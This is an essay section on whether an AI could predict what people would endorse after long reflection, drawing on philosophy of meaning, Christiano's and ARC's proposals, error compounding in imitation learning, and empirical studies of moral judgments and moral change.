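Armstrong presented splintering as a way to understand why learned systems fail out of distribution. A reader objected that a system can leave its training distribution without any change in its concepts. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs. It goes by color, so it labels a white cat "dog". The animals are different, but the classifier still takes in the same kind of pictures and chooses between the same two answers.

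Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since a remedy for one problem might work for the other. The objector replied that it matters for prevention. Developers might prevent errors on white cats by controlling where they use the classifier, but they would prevent splintering by changing how a system revises its own features. After either failure, the remedy may be the same, such as switching the system off.

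One could also say that the classifier's concept of a cat has split into color and shape, while ours has not. When predicting what people would endorse after reflection, it matters whether their own concept still works. The people who labelled the photographs would all immediately call a white cat a "cat", and a few hundred such pictures would correct the classifier. If you had explained the ventilated patient to doctors in 1940, some would probably have said "dead", others "alive", and others would have asked why you wanted to know. In Ben-David's bound, the white cats increase the divergence, but the joint error for the ventilated patient has no definite value until people settle on a rule.

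This test can mislead in both directions. People may disagree about a question that has a definite answer, as mathematicians have about the Unique Games Conjecture. They may also agree immediately on a case that their old concept never covered, because they all happen to extend it in the same way. Disagreement among people who fully understand a case is some evidence that the concept has split, but not proof.

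### Discovering a meaning or deciding on one

When the Harvard committee proposed that permanent loss of brain function is death, was it discovering what "dead" had always meant or giving the word a new meaning?

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann thought that most of our words for things in the world leave some cases undecided, which in 1945 he called *open texture*. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies. In Waismann's example, you see a cat, stroke it and hear it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The way people have used the word "cat" so far doesn't determine whether this is an extraordinary cat or a new species.

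Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. We can make a vague word such as "tall" more precise by agreeing that a tall man is at least 1.835 meters tall. "Cat" has open texture, and we cannot settle every possible case in this way because we don't know in advance which cases will be unclear. Shapiro and Roberts also discuss Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother". When one woman provides the egg, another carries the pregnancy and a third brings up the child, Blackburn thinks it is pointless to ask which is the real mother. People can decide the case one way, let the word have several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". People have done all three with "dead". Legislatures have passed definitions, the word can apply differently in California and New Jersey, and doctors speak of patients as "brain-dead".

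Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that at least some words leave less to decide. On their view, a word like "gold" refers to whatever underlying nature the usual samples share. People who knew nothing about atomic numbers were already talking about the element with 79 protons, so a chemist who exposes a convincing fake is correcting a mistake, not changing what the word means. If "dead" works like "gold", biologists might discover that death has always been the loss of brain function.

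Shapiro and Roberts take no side on whether nature has such divisions, but they note that people classify things for different purposes. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. The natural-kind view seems convincing for gold and much less so for honor. "Dead" may be in between, since it describes a biological event but is also used to decide what families and surgeons may do.

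People can be unsure what to call something even when there is a right answer. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues that Waismann fails to separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. We might not know whether his gigantic creature is a cat even if there is a fact of the matter. A predictor faces the same ambiguity, because uncertain labels could come from people who have not yet found the answer or from people whose concept does not determine one.

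Waismann himself doubted that the line between discovering and deciding is sharp. Before 1905, people assumed that two events either happen at the same time or don't. Einstein showed that whether they do depends on the observer's frame of reference. Waismann thought it absurd to describe this as a discovery about language, since "simultaneous" had only one use at the time. But he also thought that asking whether a word's meaning has changed relies on "too blurred an expression".

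Kripke raised a more radical doubt in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and you answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, you should have answered 5. Since all your past sums fit both functions, the skeptic asks what fact about you makes 125 the right answer.

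If you answer that you learned a general rule, the skeptic can reinterpret the words of the rule in the same way. If you answer that you are disposed to give the ordinary sum, the skeptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers too large for you to add. And a disposition shows only what you would say, which is not always what you ought to say. Kripke's skeptic also rejects the answer that plus is simpler, an answer close to Armstrong's way of ruling out odd extensions of a value.

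The skeptic is attacking the view that facts about what a speaker meant by a word in the past determine how to use it correctly in the future. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* calls this view classical realism. Kripke did not accept the conclusion that nobody means anything by their words, which he called "insane and intolerable". Philosophers who want a direct answer to the skeptic have mostly defended a more careful account in terms of dispositions, or held that meaning something is a basic fact that nothing simpler explains.

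Waismann's gaps appear in unusual cases, but Kripke's argument applies just as much to ordinary arithmetic, so it gives no special reason to think that moral concepts are unsettled. If something makes 125 the right answer to 68 + 57 for someone who has never done that sum, something similar may settle moral cases that nobody has considered. But past uses alone cannot settle either kind of case, so a predictor trained on them has to rely on its inductive bias for the rest.

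A predictor of reflective endorsement does not always need to know whether people are discovering or deciding. A predictor in 1940 could have correctly predicted the choice of the brain rule, even if the old meaning of "dead" did not require it, as long as every country would have chosen that rule after reflecting independently. If countries would have chosen differently, there would have been no single choice to predict.

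### Reflection with more than one possible ending

Suppose a person's sympathies on a question behave like an urn with one red ball and one blue ball. Each round of reflection draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color, because being persuaded by one argument makes similar arguments seem more plausible. In every run, the share of red balls settles down and hardly moves after 10,000 rounds, but it settles at a different value each time, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority.

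A second urn holds 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, and each drawn ball is put back without adding another. The share of red among the balls drawn approaches 70% in every run. Reflection would work this way if it gradually discovered a fixed answer. But a single run from this urn can look much like a single run from the first. Similarly, a person whose opinion has stopped changing may have found the answer, or may be far along one of many possible paths.

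The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined how far such problems go. He is attracted to the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealized version of that person would value, but it is hard to say which idealization counts.

Giving the person full information could itself change what they value. Carlsmith suspects that a being with all the relevant information would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines such a version of himself, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons it cannot explain to him. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The being might see something precious that he cannot, or it might have become a stranger with strange tastes. He also thinks that learning the same facts in a different order could produce a being with quite different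 values.

Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors, but turns most altruists who read it into egoists. Should ideal reflection include reading it? An altruist may regard the book as a kind of brainwashing before reading it, but would regard it as insightful afterward.

Letting people's own preferences determine how they reflect raises problems, because those preferences may conflict and some may be mistaken. A person who is happy to lock in their present beliefs would choose a procedure that never exposes them to the relevant facts. Appealing to the procedure they would choose once idealized is circular, because idealizing them already requires a procedure. Their approval afterward doesn't show that the procedure was good, since brainwashing that makes someone want only paperclips could also make them approve of the brainwashing.

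Allowing more time for reflection does not remove the difficulty. If Carlsmith defines his values as whatever ten copies of him would agree on after a thousand years, he can still ask why there shouldn't be a hundred copies and a billion years. He concludes that people can consult as many imaginary selves as they like, but must eventually choose what to value. On this view, these choices help create their values, so there may be no finished set of values for a predictor to find.

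### Convergence and moral facts

Carlsmith allows that many different reflection procedures could end in nearly the same place, and that even partial agreement would be useful. He doubts that any of the people he might plausibly become would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats. A model could therefore confidently predict that people would reject many futures, even if it could predict little about which of the rest they would prefer.

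The history of "dead" offers some support for convergence, since the great majority of countries with modern hospitals accepted some form of the brain rule within a few decades. But their reflections were not independent, because doctors read the same journals and transplant surgeons everywhere needed organs with a working blood supply.

Acting as if reflection converges is risky for someone who already has a firm opinion. A person who is sure that cruelty to animals is wrong, for example, could lose that conviction because of the order in which they heard some arguments. That would be a loss by their present standards, even if no outside standard exists. Some people argue that we should act as if reflection converges because we gain by following it if it does, and lose nothing if it doesn't, since every outcome is then as good as any other. This seems reasonable for someone who has no firm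 opinion on the question.

Moral realists instead hold that some moral questions have answers that do not depend on what anyone thinks, so there may be a fact about whether deleting one of Mira's copies is wrong even if people would never agree on it. If careful reflection tends to find such facts, different groups should converge on the same answers, as physicists in different countries converge on the mass of the electron. If it doesn't, a model could perfectly predict what people would endorse after reflection and still give the wrong moral answer.

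Carlsmith mainly objects that realists have not explained why our beliefs would match moral facts if those facts have no effect on the natural world. Realists can reply that mathematics raises a similar puzzle, yet people have plainly made progress there, and that an explanation may exist even if no one has found it. These are fair replies, but a developer can't use them to estimate how often reflection would converge on answers to the questions an AI will face.

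### When there is no single answer to predict

A reflection procedure could be run 100 times, varying only what its specification leaves open, such as the order of the arguments. On one question, every run would reach the same verdict, but a predictor cannot determine which. On another, half the runs would end in "acceptable" and half in "unacceptable". A predictor that outputs one number would give 0.5 for both questions, even though this reflects its uncertainty about the verdict on the first and accurately describes how the runs turn out on the second.

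A second number can separate them: the probability that two runs would agree.

| Question | Estimated chance that a run ends in "acceptable" | Estimated chance that two runs agree | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, and the predictor knows the answer | 0.98 | Nearly 1 | Little more is needed |
| Settled, but the predictor does not know the answer | 0.5 | Nearly 1 | More evidence or better reasoning |
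| Dependent on the order of the arguments | 0.5 | 0.5 | Someone choosing an answer or a stricter procedure |

Armstrong similarly distinguishes preferences that people have but have not described in enough detail from preferences that are not fully defined. More human feedback can fill in missing detail, but it may not be enough when a preference is not fully defined, so the system also needs some way to resolve the ambiguity.

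The predictor could also describe what the verdict depends on. For example, it might estimate that people who hear first from transplant patients would usually adopt the brain rule, while people who hear first from families at the bedside would usually keep the heart rule. Or it could divide the question, reporting that the ventilated patient's circulation continues, that brain function has permanently ended, and that earlier uses of "dead" did not distinguish loss of circulation from loss of brain function. A surgeon, a priest and a judge could each use that information even if they disagreed about whether to call the patient dead.

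If people's extrapolated wishes were too unpredictable, the AI Yudkowsky proposed would leave the matter undecided. That is sensible when waiting does little harm. But a hospital with one free ventilator and two patients who need it has to decide anyway. If reflection would not settle the question, the staff need a legitimate way of choosing more than a better prediction.

The second number is also hard to check. A person who has heard the arguments in one order cannot hear them for the first time in another, so even a complete record of everyone's reflections would show each person's response to only one order.

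## Simulating reflection step by step

A developer could try to predict reflection one small step at a time, rather than predicting where a thousand years of it would end. People spend ten minutes thinking about arguments every day, so a model could predict what someone would think in the ten minutes after hearing an argument about Mira, the digital person with two copies. It could then add that prediction to the record of what the person has thought so far and predict the next ten minutes.

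The person's state of mind after $n$ steps, $s_n$, includes the arguments they remember and their current verdict. A function $F$ turns each state into the next, so $s_{n+1} = F(s_n)$. The model only has to learn $F$, and there are plenty of examples of people taking a single step. It never has to directly predict $h(x, t)$, the verdict after an amount of thought $t$, for a huge $t$.

### Christiano's two proposals

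*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) describes one way to define such a process precisely. It starts with a detailed computer simulation of a person's brain, in a virtual environment with access to enormous computing power. The simulated person thinks for as long as necessary and then outputs a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. The AI doesn't need to run the simulation if it can work out roughly what the output would be. Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. An AI might be able to gain power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition, and simulated people might reach bad conclusions in such strange conditions.

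*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, describes a process closer to ordinary life. Suppose an AI is considering many possible futures, and you are alive in most of them. You compare the people you might be in 24 hours and pick the one you would most trust to decide for you, called H1. You would probably pick a version of you who had eaten over one who had missed a meal. H1 then picks H2, and so on for a very long time. The AI chooses the action that the last person in the chain would like best. H1 doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict whom H1 would pick.

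You may not know whether some alien form of life matters morally, but you can tell whether tomorrow's version of you has eaten and is safe. If each version checks on the next in this way, after enough steps one of them may understand the alien.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* does not assume that the AI can predict in any detail what people at the end of the chain, in the distant future, will think. The AI can keep people safe, gather resources for them and wait until they have worked out what they want. This avoids most of the prediction problem for decisions that can wait, but not for those that must be made today, such as whether to delete one of the Miras.

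With present technology, a developer would probably use a language model instead of a simulated brain. The developer would give the model everything a person has written about a question, ask it to continue that person's thinking for another page, add the page to the record and ask again.

### Agreeing on how to decide

People who disagree about a moral question may still agree on how to settle it. In 2022, researchers surveyed about 1,000 US online workers (not a nationally representative sample) about eight moral questions and seven ways of settling disagreements. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief in the next ten years. Most of those who did not think abortion immoral said strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious would not change their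 view.

The respondents then rated seven statements, each naming a method for reaching good social policy, such as "a good social policy comes from thinking really long about the issue". The other methods were democracy, a team of experts, a debate between well-intentioned experts, maximizing happiness, general consent, and the agreement of friends and family. On average, people agreed with all seven. They agreed more when they imagined a future society whose members were all well-meaning, better educated than today's professors and smarter than the smartest people alive. Then the researchers asked them to suppose that the method had led that society to the opposite of their own view on abortion. Agreement fell, but it stayed positive on average for every method except the agreement of friends and family.

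This is some evidence that people would accept the results of reflection even when they dislike them. However, people tend to agree with statements in surveys, and this survey never mentioned AI. Respondents on average also expected every method to move society towards their own view, and some of them must be wrong, since their views differed. This expectation explains only part of their agreement, because its correlation with support for a method was always below 0.5.

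The answers are also present endorsements, though of a procedure instead of a verdict. People gave them in a few seconds and might revise them after reflection. Someone who approves of thinking for a long time has not necessarily approved of a simulation of it, especially one that goes wrong along the way.

### Small errors over many steps

*Eliciting latent knowledge* concedes that small errors at each step may send the process "off the rails", but replies that ordinary life carries the same risk. Everyone makes choices today that affect who they will be tomorrow, and can only hope that this leads to good conclusions. That is a fair reply for real people, but a simulation of their reflection adds its own errors to the ones they would make themselves.

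Suppose each simulated step has a 0.001 probability of departing from what the real person would have thought, and the simulation never recovers. The chance that it is still faithful after $n$ steps is $0.999^n$, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. At one step per day, 1,000 steps cover less than three years and 5,000 cover less than fourteen. To have a 90% chance of staying faithful through a thousand years of daily steps, the simulation would need an error rate of about one in 3.5 million per step.

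This standard may be too strict, because the same person's real reflection could also take different paths. A fairer test is whether the simulation differs more from a real reflection than two real reflections by that person would differ from each other.

Researchers who train programs to copy human experts have the same problem. Suppose a program learns to drive by watching someone who always stays in the middle of the road. It never sees how to get back from the edge, so once a small mistake takes it there, it is out of distribution and likely to make another mistake.

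Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the program differs from the expert a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time in situations the expert gets into, and each of the $T$ steps in a task can cost at most 1. The program's total cost can then exceed the expert's by up to

$$T^2 \varepsilon.$$

At each of the $T$ steps, the program makes its first mistake with a probability of at most about $\varepsilon$, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. Since no more than $T$ steps can be spoiled in total, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the limit on the expected number of spoiled steps as the smaller of $T$ and $T^2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this number could be 10 in a task of 100 steps and all 1,000 in a task of 1,000 steps.

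Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a program predicts a sequence, using each output to predict the next. A held-out test of single steps, which supplies the correct previous output each time, would show 99.9% accuracy. When the program has to use its own previous output, one mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake happens to cancel the first. The formula they quote gives an average of about 284 mistakes over 1,000 steps.

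Ross and colleagues propose a method in which the program drives, the expert says what to do in the situations it gets into, and the program is trained on those answers. The method beat earlier ones in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. A developer could do something similar for the early steps of reflection, by showing a person 200 pages of their own simulated thinking and asking what they would think next. But nobody can serve as the expert at step 100,000. And according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, in the worst case, consulting the expert in this way is no better than plain copying.

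Errors add up much more slowly when they are easy to recover from. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost of one wrong step if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the total extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ now measured in the situations the program itself gets into. If a good driver can always get back to the middle of the road within seconds, $u$ is small however long the road is, and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

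### When reflection corrects its own errors

People often recover from mistakes in their thinking too. Someone who overlooks an objection on Monday may hear it from a friend on Thursday. Suppose the simulated verdict is off by $e_n$ after $n$ steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a step of reflection multiplies the existing error by a factor $c$, and the simulator adds a new error $d$, then

$$e_{n+1} = c\,e_n + d.$$

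If $c$ is less than 1, the error settles at $d/(1-c)$, the level at which each step removes as much error as the simulator adds. The table shows what happens when the simulation starts with no error and $d$ is 0.001.

| Factor $c$ | Error after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 1 |
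| 1.01 | 0.010 | 0.170 | Off the scale |

When $c$ is 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.01, even though the simulator makes a new mistake at every step, but when $c$ is 1.01, the simulated verdict soon becomes unrelated to the real one. After ten steps, though, the last three rows are almost identical, so a developer could not tell from a short test which of them applies.

Reflection probably shrinks some errors and enlarges others. A mistake about whether fish have pain receptors is likely to come up again and get corrected. A mistaken premise about what makes someone the same person may instead grow, because it affects which later arguments seem convincing. The timing of a mistake also matters when earlier steps influence later ones. If an urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same color, a wrong draw in the first round shifts the expected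 final share of red by a third, while one in round 1,000 shifts it by about a thousandth. It is encouraging, then, that people are best able to check the early steps.

Some errors are deliberate. *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the example of a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips and designs a ten-second advertisement. Five years after seeing it, you decide to devote your life to making paperclips. No step in between looks wrong, so checking the steps would not reveal the manipulation. As a defense, the paper proposes comparing many possible versions of you who saw different advertisements. You had no strong preference beforehand about which advertisement to see, and almost none of the other versions care about paperclips, so the AI should discount the one who does.

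But the majority can be wrong. Suppose people reason well only in one kind of air and slowly go mad in any other. Most possible atmospheres then lead to madness, and taking the average would treat madness as the correct result of reflection. *Eliciting latent knowledge* would therefore let the AI give more weight to conditions similar to the ones people are adapted to. This seems sensible for air but is harder to apply to ideas, since much of the purpose of long reflection is to hear unfamiliar arguments.

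### Measuring whether errors shrink

Let $G$ be the simulator's version of $F$, and let $\hat{s}$ be the simulated state of mind when the real one is $s$. After one more step, the gap between them satisfies

$$|G(\hat{s}) - F(s)| \;\le\; |G(\hat{s}) - G(s)| + |G(s) - F(s)|.$$

The first term on the right depends only on how the simulator treats two different starting points. A developer can study it without human data by running two simulations that are identical except for one planted mistake and checking whether their verdicts converge over thousands of steps. If they do, $c$ is below 1 for that kind of mistake.

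The second term, which corresponds to $d$, is the simulator's error on a single step from a real person's state of mind. To measure it, a developer needs people to record their thinking for weeks or months, and can then compare each recorded step with the simulated one. The developer needs both measurements because a simulator that drifts towards the same bland answer from every starting point would do very well on the first measurement, but would make a large error on the second whenever a real person was moving towards some other answer.

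Confirming a very low error rate requires checking many steps. If a developer checks 3,000 independent steps and finds no departures, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Confirming a rate below one in 3.5 million would take more than ten million steps. The checked steps would also all come from the beginning of reflection, and $d$ may be larger once the simulation reaches arguments that nobody has heard before.

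### Asking a text model about the future

Another approach skips the steps and asks a model for the result. In *Alignment: "Do what I would have wanted you to do"*, Oleg Trott suggested giving a very good language model the goal of doing what some person would have wanted after considering the matter carefully for a while. As the model got better at understanding language, it would also understand this goal better. It would not turn everyone into paperclips, because the person would not have wanted that.

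A reply to Trott's post objects that a model trained only to predict text outputs whatever would probably come after the instruction on the internet, rather than following it. A page headed "Notes From a Prompt Factory" is fiction, because there are no prompt factories. A page of blueprints for a working fusion power plant would also be fictional or wrong, since nobody knew how to build one at the time of the exchange. A better model would predict this with higher confidence and write more convincing fiction. The method works for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, because people have written many correct ones.

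Suppose a model is asked to continue a text with the heading "What humanity concluded after a thousand years of reflection". Every text under such a heading in its training data was written by someone who had not reflected for a thousand years. The model therefore predicts what present authors would write there, perhaps a science-fiction story in which humanity has come to share the author's opinions. But the developer wanted to know what people would write after actually reflecting for that long.

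Trott answered that one could just as well call humans clumps of molecules following physical laws, and that a model absorbs the knowledge of millions of authors. The objector granted that the model may have that knowledge. An accurate simulation of the molecules in someone picking an apple shows a person picking an apple, but an accurate prediction of the text under a false heading is still fiction.

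Simulating reflection in small steps helps because the internet has plenty of honest records of people thinking about a question for ten minutes. But the simulated record grows with each step. After 5,000 pages, it looks like nothing a real person has ever written, and a text predictor might reasonably continue it as a novel or as the output of another model.

The objection applies most directly to models trained only to predict text. Leading models now also learn by trial and error. When a program can check the results, as with proofs, this training can take models beyond what present authors could have written, but no program can check a conclusion people would reach in the year 3000.

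### Models trained to find the right answer

A developer might hope that training a model on checkable problems would also make it better at simulating people. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* They used five datasets in which several people had labelled each item, covering hate speech, three kinds of emotion in online posts, and which of two chatbot replies was more helpful. The models had to estimate what share of people had given a particular label.

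DeepSeek-R1 and smaller related models had learned to reason through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which rewards answers that a program can confirm, mostly in mathematics and coding. Ni and colleagues compared them with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, at five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. For each set of labels, they also selected 200 items on which people were closely divided, with between a third and half of the people in the minority.

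On the disputed items, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of the matched comparisons. Ordinary chat models did better in 70% of comparisons when asked to think step by step than when they answered directly, so reasoning as such was not the problem. The published version, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026), gives the average errors for prompts without worked examples: about 21 percentage points for chat models thinking step by step, 25 for reasoning models and 26 for chat models answering directly.

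None of these models did well. Always answering 50% would have been off by at most 17 points, although nothing given to the models indicated that these items were all disputed. A small model trained directly on thousands of human labels was off by about 16 points on average. On a random sample of items, where people mostly agreed, the reasoning models were not clearly worse than the others.

Ni and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on 40 items where DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning focused on the labelling instructions and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model's reasoning considered how people from different backgrounds might react. A simulator that reasoned like DeepSeek-R1 would make most people reason alike, so two people who begin with different views of Mira might agree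 after a few pages because of the simulator rather than for reasons of their own.

The study did not test simulated reflection, however. Its human judgments were ordinary labels, and it measured how a group divides on one occasion, while a simulator has to follow one person's thinking over time. The models are also old now, and most of the reasoning models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rewards. Some loss of disagreement might be correct if reflection brings people together, but a simulator would still have to start from the disagreements people have now.

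A developer could use a reasoning model to find arguments and a second model, trained on human responses, to predict how a particular person would react to each one. The second model would have learned only from reactions to arguments people have already heard.

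## Testing predictors against later human judgments

Nobody can look up what people would think after a thousand years of reflection, but researchers can look up what people thought a week, six years or a century after giving some earlier judgment. They can train a model on the earlier judgments, hide the later ones and score its predictions, as Evans and colleagues did over a few minutes. If $e_\tau(x)$ is people's opinion of situation $x$ after a delay $\tau$, then

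$$|f(x) - e^*(x)| \;\le\; |f(x) - e_\tau(x)| + |e_\tau(x) - e^*(x)|.$$

The test measures only the gap between the model's predictions and people's later opinions, so the gap between those later opinions and what people would endorse after long reflection remains unknown. A longer delay gives people more time to think, but other influences on their opinions are also more likely to change.

### Two weeks of kidney decisions

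Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get a single available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as how many children depended on them, how long they had waited, how much they used to drink and how many violent crimes they had committed. There were five sessions over up to two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs came up twice in every session, with the features and the two patients reordered so that participants would not recognize them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five.

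On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. People who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent, which suggests that carelessness was not the only cause of the inconsistency.

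Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then measured how much the models from different sessions agreed beyond chance. For example, if two models agree on 90% of pairs and chance would give 50%, the score is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions increased (rank correlation −0.12).

They then divided participants at the median on both measures. The stable group had 147 people with stable answers and stable models, and the unstable group had 153 people with neither. Neural networks trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, but this model did worse than the individual networks for every group. In the unstable group, networks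 trained on a single session also made more errors the further ahead they had to predict. This increase was statistically significant in three of four tests and just short of significance in the fourth.

Part of the gap between the groups is unavoidable. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time and departs from it at random, even the best predictor, which always predicts the usual answer, is wrong 20% of the time.

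### A change of mind or noise

Suppose Ruth and Omar each choose between the same two patients ten times, twice in each of five sessions. Ruth chooses patient A both times in the first session. That evening she thinks about how long patient B has been waiting, and she chooses B every time after that. Omar has no settled view and has an 80% chance of choosing B each time. Keswani and colleagues' measure of consistency pools all ten answers, so Ruth scores 0.8 and Omar scores about the same. Telling them apart requires comparing their answers within and between sessions.

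| | Ruth, who changed her mind once | Omar, who chooses B 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that differ from the usual one | 20% | About 20% |
| Chance that two answers from the same session differ | 0% | 32% |
| Chance that answers from two different sessions differ | 40% | 32% |
| Best prediction of the next answer | B, almost certainly | B, with a probability of 80% |

Disagreement within a session therefore gives an estimate of noise, and extra disagreement between sessions suggests a lasting change. But a lasting change may not come from reflection. Over the sessions, participants with stable answers tended to rely increasingly on the feature they cared about most. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. These participants may have grown tired and stopped reading the other features, in which case a developer should train on their early answers. Or they may have worked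 out what mattered to them by making the choices, in which case their later answers are better for training.

The choices would look the same under either explanation. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could test people again after a long rest, since a considered view should outlast tiredness. They could also show Ruth both of her answers and ask which one she stands by, and why. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why people changed their answers, and they call for data about people's reasons. They asked participants who finished all five sessions to describe how they had decided, but only at the end, too late to record what they were thinking when their answers changed.

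In the unstable group, the weights that people seemed to give the eight features moved a lot between sessions, but this may not mean that people were rethinking their priorities. The measure of movement adds up squared changes from each session to the next, so it can only grow. It would grow for Omar too, because his random answers would produce slightly different weights every time. The decline in agreement between distant sessions is better evidence of real change, since constant noise would lower agreement between sessions one and two as much as between sessions one and five. But that decline was small, so much of the instability over two weeks may be noise.

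With enough data, noise like Omar's does little harm to a predictor, because averaging his answers recovers his usual one. But averaging Ruth's answers mixes her present view with one she has given up. Developers can, for example, give recent answers more weight when views have changed, or make training less sensitive to random errors when answers are noisy, but they have to know whether they are dealing with change or noise.

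### Six years of survey answers

Over longer periods, researchers mostly have surveys in which different people answer the same questions each time. In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained language models on how answers to the World Values Survey changed between two rounds, then had them predict answers in the next round. The models used American answers from 2011 to predict those from 2017, and Chinese answers from 2012 to predict those from 2018. They predicted the most common answer in each of 23 American and 28 Chinese groups, such as women aged 45 to 59 with higher education and a medium income.

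On questions that appeared in every round, the best models scored about 80 out of 100 for the American groups and 82 for the Chinese ones. The same models scored 54 and 60 when they were given only a description of the group and had no training on past answers. American groups changed more than Chinese ones, and younger people changed more than older people in both countries.

A score of 80 may be less impressive than it sounds, because repeating a group's previous answer would also score well if its most common answer rarely changes in six years. The study's main results do not include that comparison. The best method also used language models trained on text written after 2018 and a list of major events from the years between the surveys. A developer trying to predict what people would endorse after reflection would not have a list of events that will happen during that reflection.

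### Moral change in old books and newspapers

Gallup's polls began in 1935, so tests that go back further have to infer people's judgments from what they wrote. In 2019, Xie and colleagues tracked moral change with word embeddings, which represent a word by numbers computed from the words that appear near it in a period's texts. *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, by Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, adds evidence from experiments in which people say what words another word brings to mind. For "smoking", they often say "unhealthy", "addiction" or "bad". A word's *moral relevance* is the share of these associations that are moral terms, and its *moral polarity* depends on how many of those terms are positive or negative.

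Nobody ran such experiments in the 1850s, so Ramezani and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the associations from how words occur together in texts. They used it to trace more than 20,000 concepts in American texts from the 1850s to the 2000s. Diseases, for instance, gained moral relevance over that time, while gods, devils and ghosts lost some.

The estimates have a correlation of about 0.67 with associations that people gave between 2011 and 2018, so they account for about 45% of the variation. No one can run the same check for the 1850s. The method also measures associations, not moral judgments, so it may show that "divorce" made people think of moral words without showing whether they would have blamed a particular couple for divorcing.

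Ramezani and colleagues describe their method as mainly descriptive but suggest that similar tools might forecast moral change. A researcher could fit a model to texts from before 1900, have it predict each word's polarity in 1950, and compare the predictions with the estimates for that decade. This would compare one text-based model with another and would not involve human judgments.

### Predicting the values of later centuries

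Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a benchmark for forecasting moral change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and divided it into nine centuries. They further trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on each century's text, producing 18 historical models. They summarized each model's answers to 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews as 19 numbers.

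In a task called PG-Predict, an algorithm goes through the centuries in order, learns the preferences of each century's model and trains a model of its own. It scores higher when the 19 numbers for the model it trained resemble those of later centuries. The simplest algorithms train on the current century's preferences. Others project past changes forward and train on the projected preferences. Each method has one version that continues from the model it trained for the previous century and another that starts again from the original model. Qiu and colleagues also compared two training techniques: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a separate reward model, and direct preference optimization, which learns from the comparisons without one.

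| Method | Starting point each century | Score with a reward model | Score without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow current preferences | Previous model | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Follow current preferences | Original model | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| First-order projection | Previous model | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| First-order projection | Original model | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Second-order projection | Previous model | 18.1 | 30.1 |
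| Second-order projection | Original model | 29.5 | 29.8 |

The scores are sums of similarities, not percentages. An algorithm that made no forecast scored highest. Projecting the trend helped the best version that used a reward model, but it still scored below every version without one. Some of the lowest scores may come from training that damaged a model's ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

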